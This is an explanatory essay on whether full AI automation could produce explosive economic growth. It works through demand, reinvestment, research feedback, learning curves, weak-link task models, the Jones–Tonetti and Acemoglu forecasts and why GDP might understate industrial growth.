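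### Who would buy the output

A commenter on the post *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the most common objection. If the economy doubles every month, the commenter asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" The commenter argued that as long as people remain in control, output should grow only as fast as people want more things.

The fastest-growing economy mostly makes machines for other machine-makers, so for some years it can double without selling households more than they buy now. But investors build machines because they expect somebody to want what the machines will eventually make. Another commenter suggested that owners could want military power, or a world remade to suit their ideology, and that neither has an upper limit. The first reader agreed this was possible but considered it a special case, very different from an extension of today's economy.

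Ordinary wants would be enough to absorb the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. The harder problem is that the people who want these goods may have no money to buy them.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas illustrates this with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The owners each want ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

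In his example, workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. Workers receive 60% of all income before automation and 5% afterwards, so the average share of extra income that people spend falls from 62% to 23.5%. Output has to equal total spending, which is a fixed amount plus that share of income. The fixed amount is 38 before automation, and lower prices raise it to only 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output therefore falls by almost half, from 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100 before automation to 40/(1 − 0.235) = 52 after it.

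The calculation assumes that owners' savings sit idle, but in Binder's economy they pay for new factories. When Imas adds investment to his model, more than half of output has to be invested to keep output at its old level. He considers this unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Full automation would create such projects, since a new set of factories could reproduce itself in about a year. Imas thinks AI is unlikely to shrink the economy, because people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably step in long before output fell by half. He still expects weak demand to hold growth back.

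Individual firms have little reason to prevent such a shortfall. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that keep all the wages they save by automating but bear only part of the lost sales, because their former workers also bought from other firms. Under plausible assumptions, owners' spending makes up only part of the loss. If replacing a worker saves a firm $60 a day and reduces the worker's spending by $50, owners would have to spend five-sixths of the savings to keep total sales the same. However, this result counts only owners' consumption, and spending on new machines would also create sales.

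Weak consumer demand could slow an industrial explosion, especially if investors lost confidence that customers would eventually buy its output. But it would not stop owners who wanted more machines for their own purposes.

### What a lead is worth

Governments are the most likely buyers whose demand has no obvious limit. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces 2.2 times as much as the other, and after five years 7.4 times as much. A country that chose to consume more of its wealth early would therefore fall behind. On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to develop AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. A government that could hold down its people's consumption for a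 few years would have an advantage.

The value of a head start depends on the doubling time. If both countries grow at the same steady rate, the leader's output relative to the follower's is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Leader's output after a two-year head start |
|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 1.06 times the follower's |
| 28 months | 1.8 times |
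| 20 months | 2.3 times |
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 6 months | 16 times |

Binder uses the fourfold figure to argue that the leader would outproduce its rival in every kind of weapon, without needing workers to make them. A country with a small population could then have more firepower than a much larger one.

This overstates the gap for the first several years. In Binder's results with half of GDP invested and half-year delays, the leader has four times its original electricity supply after 6.6 years. A follower that started two years later has slightly more than twice its original supply by then, so the leader is ahead by less than a factor of two. Weapons production could diverge sooner because it depends on machinery, whose output doubles within months.

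An arms race would not necessarily make the economy grow faster, because weapons do not add to productive capacity. Competition between countries favours high reinvestment only while they feel safe enough to delay making weapons. The turnpike theorem suggests that a state expecting a war in ten years should spend most of that time building machine factories and switch to weapons near the end. A state that feared an attack next year would have to make weapons now, so its economy would grow more slowly.

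A lead might also be hard to keep. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so other countries trading among themselves would have a much larger combined economy. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. But the United States would first need factories and suppliers that are now spread across many countries, and no country can make advanced chips alone.

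American AI companies would also have strong reasons to help foreign industry grow. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, and AI would be most valuable where it could direct them. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems teaching German workers to build robots in German factories. German engineers could then take the robots apart and copy them. To keep the country's lead, the American government would have to ban sales that were very profitable for American companies.

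### Regulation and slow adoption

Binder doubts that regulation could stop an industrial explosion, mainly because of the same competition. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another. If the United States refused them, China could gain a much larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed to refuse them, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, presents roughly annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation.

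Whether that is right depends on the kind of regulation. A company that waits two years for a building permit has not yet bought the steel, so the wait does not tie up capital the way a half-finished factory does. Companies could also apply for permits years before they needed the factories. Slow permits would then delay the start of rapid growth more than they reduced the growth rate. But a limit on the number of power stations, or on the land that industry could use, would slow growth for as long as it lasted.

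Enforcement would also be easier at first than Binder suggests. A country defying a ban would need advanced chips, which it could hardly get without TSMC and ASML. The few governments with influence over these companies could slow everyone else for years. Enforcement would become much harder once many places had automated chip factories.

Slow adoption matters less to Binder's argument. He writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few more years for companies to adopt it would make little difference next to that uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* describes AI adoption so far as extraordinarily fast and says that the obstacles people expected have not appeared. But that evidence is mostly about software, which a company can start using the same day. A steelmaker that wants to replace its workforce has to wait for robots and rebuild its plant.

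Other forecasts of widespread AI use show far slower growth. The research organisation RAND simulated 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. Added to ordinary growth of 2% a year, that would double output in about twelve years.

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo 2026), a comment on the interview, objects that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the planning model finds the fastest route that the machines allow. A forecast would also need the probability that AI becomes able to do all work and the probability that owners and governments then put half or more of the output into new machines. Binder estimates neither. Competition makes high reinvestment more likely, but the Ramsey rule cannot settle how much people would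 save, because no country has ever had to choose between consumption and factories that could double every year.

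## When technology improves as capital grows

The growth rates so far assume that machines never get better at making machines. In a real economy, some of the extra output would pay for research, and better technology would let the same capital produce more. Growth could then speed up. Economists have a simple condition for when this happens, and a fully automated economy would probably meet it. How quickly growth would speed up is much less certain.

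### Ideas and increasing returns

Two factories can use the same lathe design at once, though each needs its own lathe. Davidson (2021) bases his argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* on this difference. Copying every factory and its workers would double output without any new ideas. If technology also improved, output would more than double, because each factory would be more productive. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

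Davidson thinks increasing returns probably help explain why growth sped up over the centuries before 1900. When food was scarce, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880 people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier, so extra output no longer produced extra workers. Robots would restore the old pattern, because an economy could again turn output into labour by building them.

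The economist Michael Kremer found some support for this theory in five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their order by technology in 1500 is the same as their order by original population. Chance would produce that match once in 120 times. Still, five regions is a very small sample, and the larger ones also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

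### When growth speeds up

Write output as

Y = A × K^d,

where A is the level of technology and K is all the capital, including robots. The exponent d shows what happens when the economy doubles everything it can build. If d is 1, output doubles. If something important stays fixed, such as land, d is below 1.

Technology improves through research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last:

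growth rate of A = k × R^p / A^h.

R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent p measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time, and h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For technology to keep improving at the same rate, R^p has to rise in proportion to A^h. In the long run, doubling research effort therefore multiplies A by 2^q, where q = p/h.

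Now suppose the economy doubles both its capital and its research effort. Output rises by a factor of 2^d from the capital and 2^q from the better technology, or 2^(d+q) in total. That is more than double if

d + q > 1.

If the economy spends fixed shares of its output on capital and research, each doubling then takes less time than the one before. Erdil and Besiroglu derive this condition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) and put q at about 0.32, based on a study of American productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling the level of technology takes almost nine times as much research effort, but growth would still accelerate if d were above 0.68.

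Adding research with q = 0.32 to the economies described earlier gives these results:

| Economy | d | d + q | Does growth speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's, with a fixed workforce | 0.33 | 0.65 | No |
| Hanson's automated economy | 0.77 | 1.09 | Yes |
| Trammell and Korinek's, with fixed land and resources | 0.95 | 1.27 | Yes |
| Binder's, before any shortages | 1.00 | 1.32 | Yes |

Growth is steady only if d + q equals exactly 1. Binder meets this condition by setting d to 1 and leaving out research, which makes q zero. If d is 1, any q above zero makes growth speed up, though perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice. A sum above 1 is therefore weak evidence that growth would be much faster than Binder's.

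### A worked sequence

Suppose d and p are both 1 and q is 0.32. With p at 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The first doubling of capital takes a year. If research keeps up, each doubling of capital improves technology by 25%, so the next doubling takes a fifth less time.

For research to keep up from the start, technology would have to improve by 25% in the first year. If it now improves by about 1% a year, that would take about 22 times today's research effort. The last column instead assumes that research starts at today's level and grows with output.

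| Doubling of capital | Research starts at 22 times today's level | Research starts at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9.6 months | 11.7 months |
| 3rd | 7.7 months | 11.3 months |
| 5th | 4.9 months | 9.6 months |
| 8th | 2.5 months | 5.9 months |
| 10th | 1.6 months | 3.9 months |

If research starts at today's level, capital must double more than seven times, to about 170 times its original amount, before the growth rate doubles. Binder's solar film would run out of land after one or two more doublings of capital. Growth on Earth would therefore become much faster only if AI increased research effort well before the economy grew that large.

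### Why output could not become infinite

In the middle column, each doubling takes about 80% as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take about 12/(1 − 0.80), or 60, months. According to the equation, the economy would double infinitely many times within five years, which mathematicians call hyperbolic growth. The economist Chad Jones has published a proof, written by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, of a condition under which this happens. The proof appears in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026) and replaces a faulty one in a paper he co-wrote in 2019.

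No real economy could reach infinite output, because it would run out of materials and its factories would eventually have to copy themselves in less than a second. Davidson replies that every growth model holds only within limits and can still be useful inside them. He adds that some models predict explosive growth without infinite output. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

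Delays would end this pattern long before materials ran out. Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can head towards infinity only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop quickly shrinks towards zero. A factory has to be built before it can help build the next one. Starting from a growth rate of 0.8 a year and no construction delay, technology would have to improve tenfold for the economy to double every month. With a fixed delay of half a year, it would have to improve about 660-fold, which at q = 0.32 would take 29 doublings of capital instead of 11. Better technology would also shorten construction, but nobody knows whether construction times would fall as fast as the machines improved.

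### How likely the two studies think it is

Davidson calculated his probability of at least 10% for explosive growth this century by multiplying two others. He gave at least a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and more than a one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. His overall estimate, given in an appendix, is about 30%, so the 10% was a cautious minimum. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow because a population that grows more slowly produces fewer new researchers.

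Erdil and Besiroglu's roughly even odds mean a probability of 33–66%, assuming AI becomes able to do nearly all work this century. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low on that assumption.

They also estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth. They give five, including regulation and shortages of fixed resources, a 10–33% chance and the other four 1–10%. If the objections were independent, the chance that at least one would prevent explosive growth would be between 43% and 91%. But they expect the objections to succeed or fail together, because AI good enough to overcome one obstacle would probably overcome others. Their estimate of even odds depends heavily on that judgement.

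Their separate calculation leaves out technological progress. If a computer that replaces a worker costs $15,000, they find that an economy can grow 30% a year by investing 20% of its output. If the computer costs $150,000, the economy would have to invest all of its output. The calculation also leaves out robots and depreciation, but its larger weakness is that it assumes machines can produce far more just by having more workers use them. In its fastest-growing economy, each dollar of capital has about 60 times as many workers as today and produces almost 18 times as much output, but a lathe with 60 operators would not produce anything like 18 times as many parts.

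### When AI does the research

The estimate of 0.32 comes from an economy where people do the research. AI could increase research effort much faster than the economy grows, because better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the research equation to AI software alone. The software does the research, so R rises in proportion to A, and progress speeds up if p is greater than h. This requires q to be above 1, a much higher threshold than for the whole economy, where factories are also part of the feedback loop. In the paper's example, p exceeds h by 0.39, so software would have to double in quality about 8.5 times, an improvement of about 360-fold, before its rate of improvement rose tenfold.

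AI also has to become able to do more of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that progress keeps speeding up only if the cost of running AI and the share of research that only people can do both fall quickly enough, so the outcome depends on whichever trend is weaker.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a March 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, combines the separate loops in a network model. In it, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every field. Automation strengthens both effects and can make up for ideas getting harder to find.

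Fields that improve one another can accelerate together even if none could accelerate alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% in software and 0.5% in chips, and that a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. Alone, each field's gains would shrink from 1% to 0.6% to 0.36%. If both improved by 1% at once, each would gain a further 1.1%, then 1.21%, and so on.

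If AI suddenly multiplied all research effort by a thousand and kept it there, with q at 0.32 and p at 1, technology would triple in the first year, and the time needed to double capital would fall from twelve months to four. After five years, technology would be five times as good as at the start. But large numbers of researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiment. If p is 0.5, so that four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, technology would improve by 30% in the first year. A vast number of AI researchers could therefore speed up industry greatly within a year or only modestly, depending mostly on how well they could divide up the work.

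### From robot factories to nanotechnology

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in which growth might speed up in practice. At first, AI directs human workers, which they think could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and build more robot factories. They estimate that with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. Finally, nanotechnology produces tiny machines that copy themselves in days or weeks.

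Their estimate for robot factories is close to Binder's range of nine to fourteen months. It is much rougher than his calculation, though, so the agreement adds little confidence. The later speed-up relies on learning curves, the tendency of a product to become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience making it. If the first unit costs C, the Nth costs

C × N^(−b),

and the cost falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Solar panels, for example, have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles.

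Starting from one doubling a year, robots would have to grow 52 times as fast to double every week. The range of one to five makes an enormous difference to how many robots that would take:

| Doublings of robots before their growth rate doubles | Fall in cost with each doubling | Increase in robots before they double weekly | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52 times | 2 years |
| 2 | 29% | 2,700 times | 3.3 years |
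| 3 | 21% | 140,000 times | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 13% | 380 million times | 7.6 years |

Weekly doubling on Earth would require costs to fall much faster than solar panel costs have. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. If energy use rose in proportion to the number of robots, only the first two rows of the table would fit within that limit. Covering all of Earth's land with Binder's film would supply only about 330 times as much energy as the economy now uses, so only the first row would fit.

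Smaller machines could get around this limit. Manufacturers could make billions of tiny robots from the material in a few large ones, gaining experience without using much more energy. This is probably the best argument for moving from robot factories to nanotechnology. But experience with electric motors and gearboxes may not help much in building machines out of individual molecules, and a learning curve can't be used to predict when someone will invent the first working molecular machine.

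Cheaper robots alone would also do little for the economy as a whole, because robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Construction, machinery and metals would have to become cheaper at a similar rate. Learning curves may also exaggerate the effect of experience. If production grows steadily, costs that fall by a fixed percentage each year look exactly like costs that fall with cumulative production. The improvement may have come from years of research elsewhere, which producing robots faster would not speed up.

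### Harder ideas, slow experiments and physical limits

The most common objection to accelerating growth is that ideas are getting harder to find. Davidson replies that his models already allow for this, and that research effort could grow faster and faster once output paid for AI researchers as well as machines. That is a good answer to the claim that growth could not speed up at all, but it is less convincing about how fast growth could become. If q were 0.1 instead of 0.32 and research still kept up, capital would have to double ten times, instead of about three, before its growth rate doubled. Erdil and Besiroglu give at most a 10% chance that unexpectedly difficult research would prevent explosive growth, partly because their calculation reaches 30% growth even without technological progress.

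The objection that experiments are slow is harder to answer. Engineers have to build a new machine before they can see how it fails, and a test of whether a coating lasts a year normally takes about a year. Davidson lists physical experiments among the possible bottlenecks, but replies that AI workers could think much faster than people, choose experiments better, simulate some of them and run many at once. He gives less than a 50% chance that any bottleneck would prevent growth of 30% a year, but calls the arguments on both sides inconclusive.

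If testing new machines takes a fixed time, it would still be very difficult for the economy to double in weeks. Suppose each new generation of machines takes six months to design, build and test, and costs a fifth less than the last. If the economy starts out doubling once a year, its growth rate rises by a quarter every six months, and after four years it would double every two months. If energy use kept pace, the economy would by then use about 1,000 times as much energy as at the start, and it would reach the 3,000-fold limit for solar power on Earth about three months later. To double weekly before then, engineers would have to test new machines much faster or improve them much more each time.

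Computing is much further from its physical limits than heavy industry is. Davidson and colleagues estimate, in what they call a rough research note, that better software could make the same chips about ten trillion times as useful. Chips could also become about 200 times as energy-efficient with existing kinds of technology, and perhaps a million times with new ones. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computers on Earth could in principle do the work of ten million times the world's population, and they think physical limits are very unlikely to prevent growth of 30% a year.

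But faster thinking cannot lower the minimum energy that chemistry sets for making metals. The best plants already use at most twice that minimum, so further savings would have to come mostly from using less metal. Physical limits are therefore a weak objection to growth of 30% a year, but a much stronger one to an economy of steel and concrete that doubles every week.

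## Tasks that stay with people, and what GDP would record

All the growth rates above depend on full automation. The best argument for slow growth is that people will keep doing some tasks for decades, and even a small amount of human work can hold back the rest of the economy. GDP could also grow slowly while factories multiplied, because goods that have become cheap count for little in GDP.

### The task model

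Economists who expect slow growth often treat output as the result of many tasks, all of them necessary. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses the term "weak links" for the tasks that hold back the others. For example, one brittle rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however well its other parts worked.

Suppose that machines take over 95% of tasks and people keep the other 5%. Let M be the amount of work done on the machines' tasks and H the amount done on the people's tasks, both starting at 1. Output is then

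Y = (0.95 × M^r + 0.05 × H^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks instead of inputs. If σ is below 1, r is negative, so M^r shrinks towards zero as machines do more and more. Output then approaches a ceiling of

20^(σ/(1−σ)) × H.

At an elasticity of 0.5, this works like the average speed of a journey. If a train covered 95% of the distance instantly and the rest at its old speed, the journey would take a twentieth of the time, and no improvement to the fast part could shorten it further. At 0.3 the ceiling is much lower:

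| Work done on the machines' tasks | Output at an elasticity of 0.5 | Output at an elasticity of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 6.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 times as much | 16.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Unlimited | 20 times | 3.6 times |

An economy growing at Binder's 0.59 a year would reach 3.6 times its starting size in a little over two years. Beyond that ceiling, output could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks or more people did them. Nearly all income would go to wages, because human work would be the only scarce input, whereas most supporters of a basic income expect automation to shrink the share that goes to wages.

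The evidence that σ is below 1 is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite a review that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because part of the substitution in those studies comes from machines taking over new tasks. They also point out that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

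But those computers could not do most jobs. When machines take over new tasks, their share of income can rise even if σ is low, so the computer figures are weak evidence about AI that can replace workers.

The ceiling is also very sensitive to σ. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to them, gives 0.2 for their later work. In this example, the ceiling is 20 when σ is 0.5, 3.6 when it is 0.3, and 2.1 when it is 0.2.

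### Free software and free office work

The same formula gives the gain from making any part of the economy free. If that part accounts for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 1% at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they assume makes up half of all labour and a third of GDP. That would raise output by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 19% at 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from the published version of Jones's essay, in which replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives 19% for that case at an elasticity of 0.2.

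These are one-time gains, and their small size depends heavily on the assumption that displaced office workers stay idle. If those workers all moved to physical tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would then be about 48% instead of 19%, which is still far from explosive growth.

### What past automation suggests

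Jones and Tonetti base their projections on American automation since 1950. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. Switching brings no immediate gain, because the two cost the same at that point. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving, whereas the worker would not have improved much.

To measure automation, researchers had ChatGPT list about 150 essential tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took over each one. By these estimates, the share of tasks done by machines in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

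The next step uses total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the capital and labour used. It grew by 1.2% a year:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

The baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else unrelated to machines, was an estimated −0.1% a year at most. Capital received 35% of income, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each did. The gap was at least 3.2 points in the other five sectors studied, and at least 9.5 points in computers. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, an estimated 87% or more of the productivity growth would not have happened.

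The gap depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over tasks. If tasks became automated at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and what a language model has learned about industrial history is a weak basis for such a precise number.

Jones and Tonetti's projections also account for automation speeding up research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises only from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075. In the March draft, income is about 3% higher in 2040 and 13% higher in 2060 than it would have been with steady growth. In Jones's May slides, these gains are 4% and 15%. The often-quoted 19% for 2060 comes from the January draft, which they have since replaced.

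They run the model with three endings, in which machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of tasks, or people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so slow growth in this period comes from how slowly machines take over the tasks they can eventually do, not from tasks they can never do. If people's share of tasks fell by 1.7% a year, it would take almost 80 years to go from 19% to 5%.

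If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth in the same model would exceed 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always needed people. In the newer version of the model, growth reaches 13% in 2040.

A single number for the strength of the feedback explains the difference. Growth explodes if this number is above 1:

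feedback ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate)/3%.

The 0.5% is how fast people improve, the 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ), and the 3% is the growth rate of total output. Automating tasks at the historical rate of 1.7% gives a feedback of just under 1, and automating them at the computer rate of about 4% gives about 2. The threshold is 1.75%, just above the historical rate. Slightly past the threshold, growth would speed up so slowly that crossing it would not matter for a long time. But the model gives no reason to think that AI will take over tasks at the same speed as past machines.

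Other models with weak links allow faster growth. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find that growth can become explosive even though machines take over the last tasks very slowly, and that wages stagnate in the long run.

### Acemoglu's forecast, two years later

Acemoglu's forecast that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years dates from 2024. He multiplied the share of economic activity that AI affects by the costs it saves there, a method that Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses. If AI profitably performs 5% of tasks and saves about 14% of their cost, productivity rises by

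0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7%

over the decade. Extra investment brings the increase in GDP to about 1%.

Both inputs describe the AI of 2024. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that the evidence on savings came mostly from tasks that were easy for AI, and that complex work that depended on context seemed much harder to automate. The same multiplication can also produce large estimates. With half of all tasks and savings of 50%, it would give 25%, although it becomes less accurate for changes that large.

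AI has since become able to do much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. That time was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported up to 27 hours for public models. Most of these tasks involve software, so the results are weak evidence about nursing or plumbing. But an estimate that limits AI to 5% of all tasks until 2034 now looks much too low, at least as an estimate of what AI will be able to do.

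Newer forecasts of GDP are higher than Acemoglu's but still modest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public each had a median forecast of 2.5% growth a year. Official and private forecasts for the medium run are typically about 2%. If AI accounts for the whole difference, it would add about 5% to GDP over ten years, five times as much as Acemoglu predicted.

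The survey also found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how quickly AI will improve. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise traces most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Better AI alone may therefore not change many economists' minds. Jones gives them some reason for patience by pointing to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race for driverless cars.

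### Moving workers to the remaining tasks

The ceiling of 3.6 in the first example assumes that people do no more of the remaining tasks than before. In practice, many of those whose work machines took over would look for other work. If people once did everything and now do one task in twenty, each remaining task can have twenty times as many workers. Even if every task has to rise in the same proportion, which means an elasticity of zero, production can then increase twentyfold. With some substitution it can increase further:

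| Elasticity between tasks | Ceiling if freed workers stay idle | Ceiling if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Something similar can happen inside a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are more radiologists today and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks.

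The last column exaggerates the possible gain from here, since machines already do most tasks. If Jones and Tonetti's 81% is right, people would go from doing 19% of tasks to 5%, which allows only 3.8 times as much labour on each remaining task. At an elasticity of 0.3, output in their model could then rise to at most about 8.5 times today's level, or three doublings. This limit also assumes that a former accountant can rewire a house as well as an electrician can. Their long-run projections already let workers move between tasks in this way, so the reply weakens the simple examples but not the slow path to 2060.

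### What machine factories need from people

The tasks people keep may not be the ones that limit industry. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still do some jobs for decades, such as comforting a confused patient with dementia, teaching a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. A steelworks can double its output without more kindergarten teachers, and *Weak links and limits to economic growth* argues that most of the work people still do after about 2030 will likewise be unnecessary for industrial expansion.

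The task model combines all output into one total, so it doesn't show which sectors a shortage of workers would limit. If we calculate the output of machine-building separately, a shortage of teachers limits schooling but doesn't directly affect the number of machines. The maximum growth rates from the input-output tables would still apply to industry if machines could do every task in its supply chain.

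Rewiring is an awkward example of a task that might stay with people. Construction makes up almost a fifth of Binder's fastest-growing economy, and every new factory needs wiring. New buildings are much easier for robots than old ones, because engineers can design new buildings around what robots do well. But machinery breaks in unexpected ways, and repair may be one of the last physical jobs that people give up.

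Industry could still grow a great deal if people had to do a small share of the work. Suppose that a tenth of all workers are in the industries that make machines, buildings and their materials. If automation left people with one in a hundred of the tasks there, the same workers could support 100 times as much output. If half of all workers in the economy moved to these industries, they could support 500 times as much, or about nine doublings. Binder's solar film would run out of land at about that point. Human work would stop growth much earlier only if people kept a larger share of the tasks, or if very few people could learn the tasks that remained.

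A forecast of slow industrial growth for decades therefore can't rest on a low elasticity alone. It also has to assume that machines will take over physical work in mines, building sites and factories at something like the historical pace. Yearly doubling would require robots that can do practically all of this work, including repairs, at no higher cost than people. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade, and that economic growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. These predictions rest partly on extending METR's trend from software to physical tasks, which is the least certain step in the argument. The case that such robots would allow very fast growth is much stronger than the case that they will exist by 2030.

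### Why GDP could lag behind

Even if industry doubled every year, the growth might not show up in GDP. The economist William Baumol's classic explanation is now called cost disease. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago, yet musicians' pay has risen because orchestras had to compete for workers with industries that became more productive. Concerts therefore became more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and the activities whose productivity improved least took up a larger share of people's spending.

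GDP uses prices to add unlike things together. Suppose an economy produces 50 units of manufactured goods and 50 hours of human care, each priced at $1. Automation doubles the output of goods every year, while the quantity and price of care stay the same. People want more goods, but they wouldn't buy twice as many at the old price, so the price falls. If the elasticity of substitution between goods and care is 0.5, each doubling of goods cuts their price to a quarter.

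American statisticians calculate each year's growth at both the old and the new prices and take an average. In the first year, the calculations are:

- At the old prices, output rises from $100 to 100 × $1 + $50 = $150, or by 50%.
- At the new prices, it rises from 50 × $0.25 + $50 = $62.50 to 100 × $0.25 + $50 = $75, or by 20%.

The average they use, the geometric mean, gives growth of 34%. It falls quickly in later years:

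| Year | Output of goods | Price of goods | Goods' share of spending | GDP growth that year | GDP since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | $1 | 50% | | 1 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 25 cents | 33% | 34% | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 6 cents | 20% | 22% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 1.6 cents | 11% | 13% | 1.8 times |
| 4 | 16 times | 0.4 cents | 6% | 7% | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 0.1 cents | 3% | 4% | 2.0 times |

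After five years the economy makes 32 times as many goods, but its GDP has only doubled. At the original prices, GDP would have risen 16.5-fold. Those prices would greatly overstate what the extra goods were worth to people, who by then would pay almost nothing for another unit. The lower figure would still be a poor guide to how much steel or how many weapons the economy could make.

Land would affect GDP in much the same way as care. Nobody can produce more land in a good location, so people would bid up rents as they got richer. GDP includes rents, even an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, so land's share of GDP would grow.

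How far GDP lags depends on how much more people buy as goods get cheaper. If the elasticity were 1, each doubling of goods would only halve their price. Goods would keep half of all spending, and GDP would grow by 41% every year.

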